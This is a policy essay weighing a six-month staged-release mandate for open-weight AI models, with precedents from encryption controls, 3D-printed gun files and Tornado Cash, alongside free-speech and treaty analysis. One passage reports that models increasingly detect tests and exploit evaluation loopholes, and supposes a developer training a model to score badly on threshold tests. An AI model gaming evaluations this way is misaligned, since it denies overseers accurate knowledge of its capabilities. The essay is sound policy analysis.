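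From January 2000, US companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single review, and anyone posting source code publicly only had to tell officials where it was. Foreign competition had made the old rules hard to defend. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users. For years Netscape's international browser used keys so short that a researcher in France broke one in eight days in 1995. People abroad could easily get PGP if they wanted it, but most used whatever encryption came with their browser.

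### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department demanded that the company remove the files while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed arms export. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites.

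The company sued in 2015 and lost the early rulings. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish the files. The Second Amendment Foundation, its co-plaintiff, says in *Defense Distributed v. Platkin* that the company then posted them under a State Department licence. On July 31, days after the files went up, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement at the request of several states.

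The government moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department in 2020. The new rules still required a licence to post gun files online if the files were ready to load into a 3D printer. This requirement took effect in 2021, after more litigation, and is one of two exceptions to the exclusion for published material. The other exception covers encryption software and now requires little more than notice.

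New Jersey went further than the federal government. Judge Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the state's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018. The company took the files off its website and began mailing USB drives and memory cards to customers instead. In November the state made it a crime to distribute such files, by any means, to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed manufacturer. According to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, the law applies even if the server is overseas.

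Defense Distributed has published its files online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. The threat of prosecution changed how an identifiable American company behaved, but it couldn't remove the copies that had been circulating since 2013.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. Its developers built it on the Ethereum blockchain from smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically. In 2020 they permanently gave up the power to change or remove at least 20 of these contracts, just as a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

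North Korean hackers used the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and on August 8, 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned its website and 37 smart contracts. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts source code, removed the project's code and suspended developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code later that month. In September the Treasury said the sanctions did not forbid publishing or studying the code, and GitHub restored a read-only version.

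GitHub had removed more than the law required because it couldn't tell what the sanctions covered. Hubs would probably do the same under a vaguely worded staging mandate. The smart contracts kept running, but the analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that deposits fell by about two-thirds in the first month.

Six users sued, and Judge Willett (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that the Treasury exceeded its powers. The sanctions statute lets the Treasury block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the court found that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Sanctions on a Chinese lab's published weights might face a related objection, although Moonshot, for example, still has rights in Kimi K3 that nobody had in the contracts.

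Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that the ruling left prosecutors' powers largely unchanged. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on two other charges.

### How model weights differ

| | PGP | Liberator pistol | Tornado Cash | Powerful open-weight model |
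|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Roughly 20 MB of source code for version 5.0 | A few megabytes | At most 24 KB per contract | 1.5 TB for GLM-5.2 |
| Cost of an equivalent | Months of work by one or a few programmers | A small team and a printer | A small team | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Capable producers | Hundreds of companies, and many individuals | Many hobbyists | Many blockchain programmers | Perhaps a dozen companies |
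| Hardware needed for use | A home computer | A 3D printer | A home computer | Several data-centre chips |
| Speed of obsolescence | Useful for decades | Slow | Slow, since the contracts still run | Newer models overtake it within months |

Training an equivalent model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned diffusion rule, would cost roughly $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to use. The run would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth as much computation, so its main run would cost less than $5 million under the same assumptions.

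A six-month delay is much more feasible for AI models than it was for encryption because the models are so expensive to build. Two programmers in Brisbane could not build Larkspur's model from scratch, and a regulator would have to watch only a few domestic companies with offices and bank accounts. Running the model also takes hardware, so someone who gets an early copy may have to rent chips from a company subject to the law.

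The size of a model's weights does little to stop people from moving them across borders. GLM-5.2's weights would fill about 500 million pages at 3,000 bytes a page, which is too many to print as a book, but they fit on one hard drive.

Several of the few producers are foreign companies with commercial reasons to publish, so the small number of producers is less reassuring than it looks. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or merely decides who can get it easily. The API stage may also help foreign labs catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on another model's outputs, whereas competitors of encryption exporters had to write their own code.

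Because models become obsolete quickly, six months covers much of the period when a model is unusually dangerous, and a leaked copy soon loses value. But the wait is also expensive for Larkspur, whose model may be out of date by the end, so the company is more tempted to evade the law.

### Failure to contain and failure to delay

The State Department's letter about the Liberator did not delay anyone who wanted the files, because they were already public. The government was also too late to stop the first version of PGP. A government enforcing a staging mandate would be in a much better position, because the mandate would apply while Larkspur still had the only copies of its weights.

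Encryption controls gave some developers a reason to wait. Bernstein went to court instead of posting his code, and Sun held back a product while officials investigated. These delays support a mandate more strongly than the eventual spread of encryption counts against one. But the controls mostly delayed law-abiding companies and their customers, while people who actively wanted strong encryption got it anyway. A mandate meant to delay misuse has to delay the people who actively seek a model to misuse it.

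Even a temporary delay can be useful. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that well-aligned closed systems could use their lead over open ones to warn people and prepare defences. A mandate could preserve some of that lead if Larkspur would otherwise publish a model as capable as the best closed ones, but the delay would be much less useful if defenders did nothing with it.

### Are model weights speech?

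Publishers of encryption code and gun files both relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech against American governments. Larkspur would probably do the same. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled, and appeals courts have reached different conclusions about computer code.

The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion treated encryption source code as expressive because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court extended this reasoning to source code generally, comparing it to a musical score that only trained people can read. A third court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do.

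In February 2026 the court hearing the New Jersey case took a narrower view. Krause rejected the comparison with music, because code can perform a task without expressing anything. Under the court's test, judges must consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys. Purely functional code with no expressive use gets no protection. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files communicated and had declined a chance to add those facts.

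Josh Blackman, one of the company's lawyers, had taken a broader view in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020), which relied on a Supreme Court statement that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause answered that the statement was not part of the holding. The company has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected without further evidence of expression. According to Edwards, the Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26. This shows that at least one justice was interested, but the Court may still decline the case.

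Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licensing regime also makes sense for a staging mandate, because a court defeat could end the delay permanently. The strongest challenge to this advice is the argument by Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, that weights are pure speech, which would make procedural protections insufficient. The usual objection is the opposite, that weights are just numbers.

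Paradis separates a language model's weights, which are data, from the algorithms that use them. The weights encode a huge collection of human writing, and developers choose what goes into it, much as an editor does. The Supreme Court has protected curated collections of other people's speech even when software does the curating. Paradis also argues that weights are still protected even though people can't read them, since people can't read a digital image file either until software decodes it.

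The comparison with an image is weaker than it first appears, because decoding an image file reproduces a picture someone chose, while a model's weights can produce countless answers that nobody at the company has seen or approved. Paradis accepts that language models are more abstract than ordinary compression but doubts that this difference is decisive under existing law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* instead treats AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) concludes that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

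Krause's test could produce different answers for different releases. Larkspur would have a better claim if it published weights for researchers studying how the model represents ideas than if it advertised them as a tool for automating office work. Most releases serve both purposes, so the outcome would be open to dispute.

### What a speech claim would mean for a delay

If weights aren't speech, the government would need only a rational reason for the six-month wait. If they are speech but partly functional, like the code in the DVD case, it would probably have to show that the mandate serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary. The availability of foreign models would then matter legally as well as practically, because Larkspur could argue that the delay achieves nothing when a similar model is already on ModelScope. That argument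 might not win, since the trial judge in the DVD case granted an injunction even though copies were already widespread.

If Paradis is right, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A mandate covering every large model would be vulnerable. It would have a better chance if it covered only models that had shown serious cyber or biological capabilities in testing, and allowed early release for a model whose risks turned out to be low. Keeping API access open would also help, because TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases much of its case on people's right to receive a model's outputs, and the public could still receive them during the wait.

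The Bernstein panel objected to officials' broad discretion and to the lack of firm deadlines and adequate court review. A fixed waiting period avoids the problem of discretion, because no official would decide whether Larkspur's ideas were acceptable. But it also delays harmless models, so the law should let a developer go before a judge within days to argue that the law doesn't cover its model. The government should have to prove its case in court to extend the wait beyond six months.

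If quick court review led a judge to suspend the mandate in the second week, Larkspur could publish that afternoon, and a government victory on appeal would come too late to stop the release. To prevent this, Congress could keep the mandate in force for a short, fixed time while an appeals court considered an urgent request.

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not use the First Amendment to challenge a US-mandated delay. But Americans who wanted to download Kimi K3 might have a claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. If weights are speech, making American hubs withhold a foreign model, even for only six months, would raise similar objections.

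## Must a staged-release mandate be international to bind?

Even if a government wrote a mandate that covered Larkspur's affiliates, put duties on every hub it could reach and won every court case, a lab in another country could still publish an equally capable model in the second month. Whether the mandate would then have failed depends on whom the government wanted to bind.

### Developers, users and the rest of the world

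The least ambitious aim is to make domestic developers obey, so that Larkspur and the companies it controls wait six months. This takes very little help from abroad, because the state can fine Larkspur at home. An ordinary treaty on sharing evidence would be enough for a few hard cases, such as an independent licensee whose emails the home state can't demand.

A government might also want to stop its residents from lawfully getting equivalent weights early. It can do this alone too, by regulating hubs, cloud companies and business users, although an American version would face free-speech objections. Such a rule mainly disadvantages the country that adopts it, since its companies would have to do without a model that their foreign competitors were already using.

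The government needs other countries' cooperation only if it wants to prevent anyone in the world from downloading equivalent weights before the wait ends. It would then need the cooperation of every country with a developer that could publish such a model in time. The security case for staging depends mostly on this aim, because attackers can work from anywhere. But a mandate could still partly succeed, for example by keeping equivalent weights offline for three months instead of six.

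### How long the world waits

Suppose Larkspur would publish its weights immediately if the law allowed it. The mandate delays publication by D months. A foreign developer whom the mandate doesn't bind publishes equivalent weights after L months, counting from the day Larkspur could have published. Then

months the world waits = the smaller of D and L

| L, with D = 6 | Wait under a national mandate | Wait if the foreign developer must also stage its release |
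|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0 months | 0 months | 6 months |

If L is nine months, Larkspur still publishes first after its wait, and foreign cooperation could not have improved the outcome. If L is three, the foreign developer publishes halfway through the wait, and Larkspur must hold back its model for another three months even though anyone can download an equally capable one. If L is zero, the foreign weights are already online when Larkspur's wait begins, and the mandate delays only Larkspur.

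The last column assumes that the foreign developer's own six months start when its model is ready, so a model ready in month three comes out in month nine. An agreement therefore adds exactly the months that a national mandate loses, which is none when Larkspur is far ahead and the most when the two are level. The lags that researchers measured in 2026, roughly four to eight months, suggest that an agreement would add at most about two months for a model at the closed frontier.

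A government that doesn't know L shouldn't estimate the wait from the average L, because a nine-month lead produces no more delay than a six-month one. If L were equally likely to be nine, three or zero months, its average would be four months, but the average wait would be (6 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3 months.

The formula also overstates the mandate's effect if Larkspur would have staged its release anyway. If Larkspur would have waited two months voluntarily, the mandate adds four months when L is nine, one month when L is three, and nothing when L is zero.

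Two models are rarely equivalent in every respect, so L depends on the capability being compared. Kimi K3, for example, matched the best closed models in front-end coding but not in attacking a browser. A government worried about cyberattacks should measure L with cyber tests, even if a general index is easier to find.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Users can remove the refusals from a foreign open-weight model, so they could get dangerous assistance from one before anyone publishes weights as good as Larkspur's.

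L can also change in response to the mandate. A foreign lab might hurry to publish while Larkspur has to wait, or train on answers from Larkspur's API. In June, the day after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Qwen. A Lawfare essay treats both releases as deliberate responses to the order against Anthropic. The releases are decent evidence that publishers time their releases around American restrictions, but not that a restriction speeds up development.

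The effect could be larger over several years. CSIS warned that the diffusion rule might lead middle-tier countries to gradually move away from American control and build enough of their own AI to be autonomous. A staging mandate that annoyed enough governments could likewise create new open-weight developers, and so shorten L for later models.

L could also get longer. Some developers build on other companies' published weights and would have to wait for Larkspur's. Foreign governments may also slow their labs for their own reasons, as China's draft export controls might do.

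### The case for coordination

With several foreign developers, only the earliest unrestricted release matters. Suppose three foreign labs, each in a different country, would match Larkspur's model after three, five and nine months.

| Countries that join the home country | First release by an unbound foreign lab | Months the world waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 3 | 3 |
| The five-month and nine-month labs' countries | Month 3 | 3 |
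| The three-month lab's country | Month 5 | 5 |
| The three-month and five-month labs' countries | Month 9 | 6 |

A treaty's effect depends much more on which countries sign it than on how many do. For this model, an agreement with only the leading foreign lab's home country would add two months to the three-month wait. A pact of a hundred countries would not change the wait if that country stayed out.

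Many countries have no staged-release rule to coordinate. *Beyond the Binary* found no international consensus on open-weight models in July 2025, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices compulsory. A developer that wanted to leave a strict country would therefore have plenty of places to go, though its staff, investors and chip suppliers might make the move difficult.

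Coordination would also make a mandate easier to sustain politically. Larkspur's most persuasive complaint to legislators would be that foreign rivals win its customers while it waits, and that complaint would be much weaker if the rivals had to wait too. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a related point in September when he warned against a race to the bottom on safety and called national action essential and global coordination indispensable, according to The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026).

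### The case for going first

A country that waits for a treaty gives up the delay that a national mandate could provide in the meantime, because foreign developers keep working during negotiations. In November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to eight months, the closed models on sale when he spoke will have downloadable equivalents before that year is over.

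A treaty is also hard to correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A treaty raises the risk of entrenchment because all its members would have to agree to change a badly chosen capability threshold, while a legislature can change one in a single vote. Trying the rule in one country first would show whether six months is too long and whether developers can cheat on the API stage.

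A country that acts alone may also lead others to follow its rules. A large market can require foreign developers to comply as a condition of selling there, as the EU does with its AI Act. In what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", companies often adopt EU standards everywhere because a single standard is cheaper, and other governments then copy the rules. The effect would be weaker for a staged-release mandate. A company that redesigns a product for Europe can sell the same design elsewhere at little cost, but one that delays releasing its weights worldwide loses users wherever a competitor is free to publish.

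Coordination could also be much less formal than a treaty, since perhaps a dozen companies can train a model near the frontier. Two or three governments might reach an understanding without involving other countries, and each could keep its own statute.

Even a three-month delay would let software companies test their products with Larkspur's API and fix many of the weaknesses it finds. Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time but argues that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI, because developers worldwide now share their improvements.

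### Does a mandate lose the race with China?

The usual political objection is that any rule that slows American developers helps Chinese ones. R Street Institute makes a version of this objection in a subtitle, warning that fear of open-source AI is "ceding ground to China".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the broader belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief holds only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the lead makes the country safer on balance. Abiri thinks all three premises are false. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that abandons a safety rule to gain a few months gives up the rule permanently,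 even though the lead soon disappears.

This is a good answer to people who want no rules at all, but if capabilities spread that quickly, L is small and a national staging mandate delays the world by very little. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the case for acting alone as well as the race argument, and someone who accepts it has reason to favour an agreement with China, or to limit the mandate to models that are well ahead.

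The premise about slowing companies down applies differently to a staged-release mandate. Much of the research Abiri relies on concerns environmental regulation, where companies sometimes responded to stricter standards with better products. A waiting period is unlikely to lead to a better model. But it doesn't restrict training, internal use or API sales, so most of an AI company's business would continue. The delay would mainly hurt the company's chances of having the open-weight model that other developers build on. Six months is a long time in that competition, which Chinese labs already lead.

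On the third premise, which concerns safety, Abiri argues that deregulation spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone, including rivals. This applies directly to published weights. If Larkspur publishes its weights on the first day to keep America ahead in open models, a Chinese lab and a criminal group can both download them that afternoon.

### A small agreement among leading producers

Judging by the evidence from 2026, the smallest agreement that could make much difference would include the United States, China and France, which together have the leading developers and jurisdiction over Hugging Face and ModelScope. France would probably need the EU to act with it on model hubs. Each government would forbid its developers to publish a covered model's weights until six months after the model's API opened, and would require hubs to check the dates. Other countries could join later, particularly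 if one of their labs came within six months of the frontier.

Verification would be easier than in most arms control. Counting warheads requires access to military bases, but anyone with a browser can see whether and when a model appeared on a hub. The date a public API opened is nearly as easy to establish. Members could also test a published model to see whether it was above the threshold, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

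The conditions a developer must meet before publication are harder to check. A developer could open an API at a price nobody would pay and call that public access. It could also train a model to score badly on the threshold tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so officials could miss a dangerous capability even when the developer was honest. The agreement would need to set a minimum standard for the API stage and give every member the right to run its own tests during that stage.

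If Moonshot published in month two with Beijing's tacit approval, no penalty could restore the lost four months. But the other members could excuse their own developers from the rest of the wait. This would hardly reduce security, because equivalent weights would already be public, and it would cut Moonshot's commercial head start from four months to perhaps a few days. Such a clause would make cheating less profitable without the need for sanctions. It would also give Larkspur a reason to claim that every new foreign model was equivalent to its own, so the members would have to agree in advance on tests for equivalence.

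A government can also deny responsibility for a release. Suppose an anonymous account posts the weights of a covered Chinese model on a file-sharing network. Investigators could probably identify the model within a day by sending the same prompts to the leaked model and the developer's API and comparing the answers. But that wouldn't show who posted the weights. The developer could say they were stolen, which might be true.

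The agreement could hold each country responsible for any early publication of a model trained there, whoever posted it. This would give governments a strong incentive to make their labs protect the weights, but an outsider could deliberately destroy the agreement by stealing and publishing a model. Under a more forgiving rule, a leak would free the other members' developers and trigger a joint investigation, and members could penalize a country only if its labs leaked repeatedly.

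### Mutual recognition of stages

Under mutual recognition, countries that already have mandates would accept an API stage completed in another member country. Suppose the developer Larkspur opens its API at home on January 1 and in a second country on April 1, and both countries require six months of local access before anyone publishes the weights. Larkspur could publish on July 1 under its home law but would have to wait until October 1 to comply with the second country's law. With mutual recognition, it could publish on July 1 under both laws.

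Any two countries with mandates could begin mutual recognition without China. But recognition doesn't restrict any additional developers, so it doesn't lengthen the worldwide delay in the short run. Its main benefit is to reduce the burden of having many national mandates, which might make a third or fourth country more willing to adopt one.

It would also bring back jurisdictional arbitrage within the group. If one member accepted an API with a hundred invited users as "public", developers would complete their stage there. The members would have to agree on how many users a release needs to count as public, in which countries and at what price. They could verify most of that from company records and by opening accounts themselves. If one country's regulator became too lenient, the others could stop recognising stages completed there. That response would be proportionate, and a single ministry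 could carry it out.

### Market access and certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes a stronger incentive. An international body would certify countries, rather than individual companies, as meeting agreed standards for overseeing AI. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country inputs such as specialised chips.

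Aviation already works somewhat like this. American officials assess whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly. They downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. The penalty applied to every Mexican airline, including safe ones, so they all had a reason to press their government to improve its supervision.

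For staged release, a country would earn certification by adopting and enforcing a mandate. Its labs could then sell API access and AI products throughout the members' markets. The founders would need to be large markets, which in practice means the United States, the EU or both. China wouldn't have to join at the start, since the scheme is meant to make staying out expensive.

An inspector could check whether a country had a law, a regulator and a record of prosecutions without examining every lab. But a country could pass the inspection with a good statute and a regulator who ignored certain violations. Withdrawing certification would also punish companies other than the lab at fault. If China lost its certificate over one early release, the import ban could apply to Chinese washing machines whose designers had used an uncertified model, and European governments with exporters to protect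 might hesitate to impose it.

The threat would also deter some developers more than others. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and would have a great deal to lose, but a lab that gave its weights away and earned its money at home would lose much less. People abroad could also still download that lab's models, since downloads don't pass through customs.

| | Small producers' agreement | Mutual recognition | Certification and market access |
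|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States, China and France at first | Any countries with mandates | Large markets |
| What members can verify | Publication dates well, API conditions less well | Length and quality of the API stage | Laws and enforcement records |
| What follows a breach | Other members' developers may publish | Members stop recognising the country's stages | The country's companies lose access to markets |
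| Effect on the worldwide wait | Up to the full six months | None directly | Depends on how much foreign labs sell to members |

### The sovereignty objection

An agreement among three or four governments would let them decide when everyone else could have the best open-weight models. Countries that don't build such models but have planned their public services around downloading them could reasonably object.

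They are concerned about control more than price. Cheung and Wang summarise an argument by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei that a ministry using a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A closed model from a domestic company would keep the data in the country and let the ministry inspect the system, but the ministry could still lose access. Only a ministry that holds the weights can keep using the model whatever the developer decides.

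The American order in June made this fear much more concrete. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that industry executives were "unnerved" by the order and thought it might undermine the government's programme for selling American AI abroad. A staging mandate would leave the API open, but after June a ministry might not trust it to stay open, and might suspect that a six-month wait would grow to twelve.

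In October, after Beijing proposed its export controls, Vivek Chilukuri examined what they might mean for AI sovereignty in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS, and saw a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) had already noted reports from July that officials and companies discussed options as severe as barring public release of the most advanced models. A country that chose Qwen to avoid depending on Washington may therefore depend on Beijing for the next version.

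Even free weights can bring a kind of dependence. An essay in Lawfare compares them with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to developing countries two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover its position in a network it could no longer do without. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can take back a model a country has already downloaded, but it fits better for the country's reliance on updates, compatible chips and engineers who know the system.

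The objection is weaker against a fixed wait. A country that relies on open weights might prefer a public rule with a known end date to today's situation, where either Washington or Beijing could cut off new models without notice. This preference is likely only if the members promise in the agreement not to extend the wait or interrupt foreign governments' API access during it. They could also let trusted foreign institutions run the weights in secured facilities before publication, though each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

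A government that lacks the hardware to run a two-trillion-parameter model gains little from having its weights six months earlier. At a UN summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The producers' governments could offer to help pay for these pools in return for support for the waiting period. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and chips would come much closer to that than API credits.

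### The international initiatives of 2026

None of the main initiatives of 2026 included a rule on the order or timing of a model's release.

| Initiative | Participants | Closest provision to a release rule |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 founding countries | None reported |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before deployment |
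| Paris Call, November | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| UN secretary-general's proposal, November | Addressed to all UN members | An agreed testing regime |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out the Japanese lab Sakana AI.

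In its one passage on open weights, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing that risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. This doesn't oblige anyone to open an API first or delay release. The signatories do commit to comply strictly with standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. If France adopted a staging mandate, Mistral would therefore have promised to obey it, though French law would already require that.

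Other parts of the Call could support a later agreement. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments could use it to decide whether a foreign model is equivalent to a delayed domestic one. Mistral, the most important European developer of open-weight models, and Hugging Face, the largest hub for them, both signed. But *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

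The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, has almost the opposite purpose from a staging mandate. Zweifel-Keegan describes its aims as promoting open-source collaboration, closing digital divides and making AI safe and accessible. Cheung and Wang compare it with the development bank that China launched a decade earlier, but offering access to models instead of loans. Neither account mentions a release rule. An organisation whose main attraction is free access to Chinese models would have trouble telling its members to wait for them, unless Beijing had already decided to hold the models back. In that case, the organisation might become a convenient way to give members access before everyone else.

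When Guterres made his proposal at the Barbados summit on November 23, he suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A waiting period could become one of those baselines, but he didn't propose one. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to lead the negotiations (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

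The September statement is the most useful starting point for a release rule. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing by independent evaluators before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments could require a model that crossed that threshold to stay at the API stage until the states had met. The signatories of the published statement included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the American or Chinese president, whose countries' labs are the most likely to publish such a model first.
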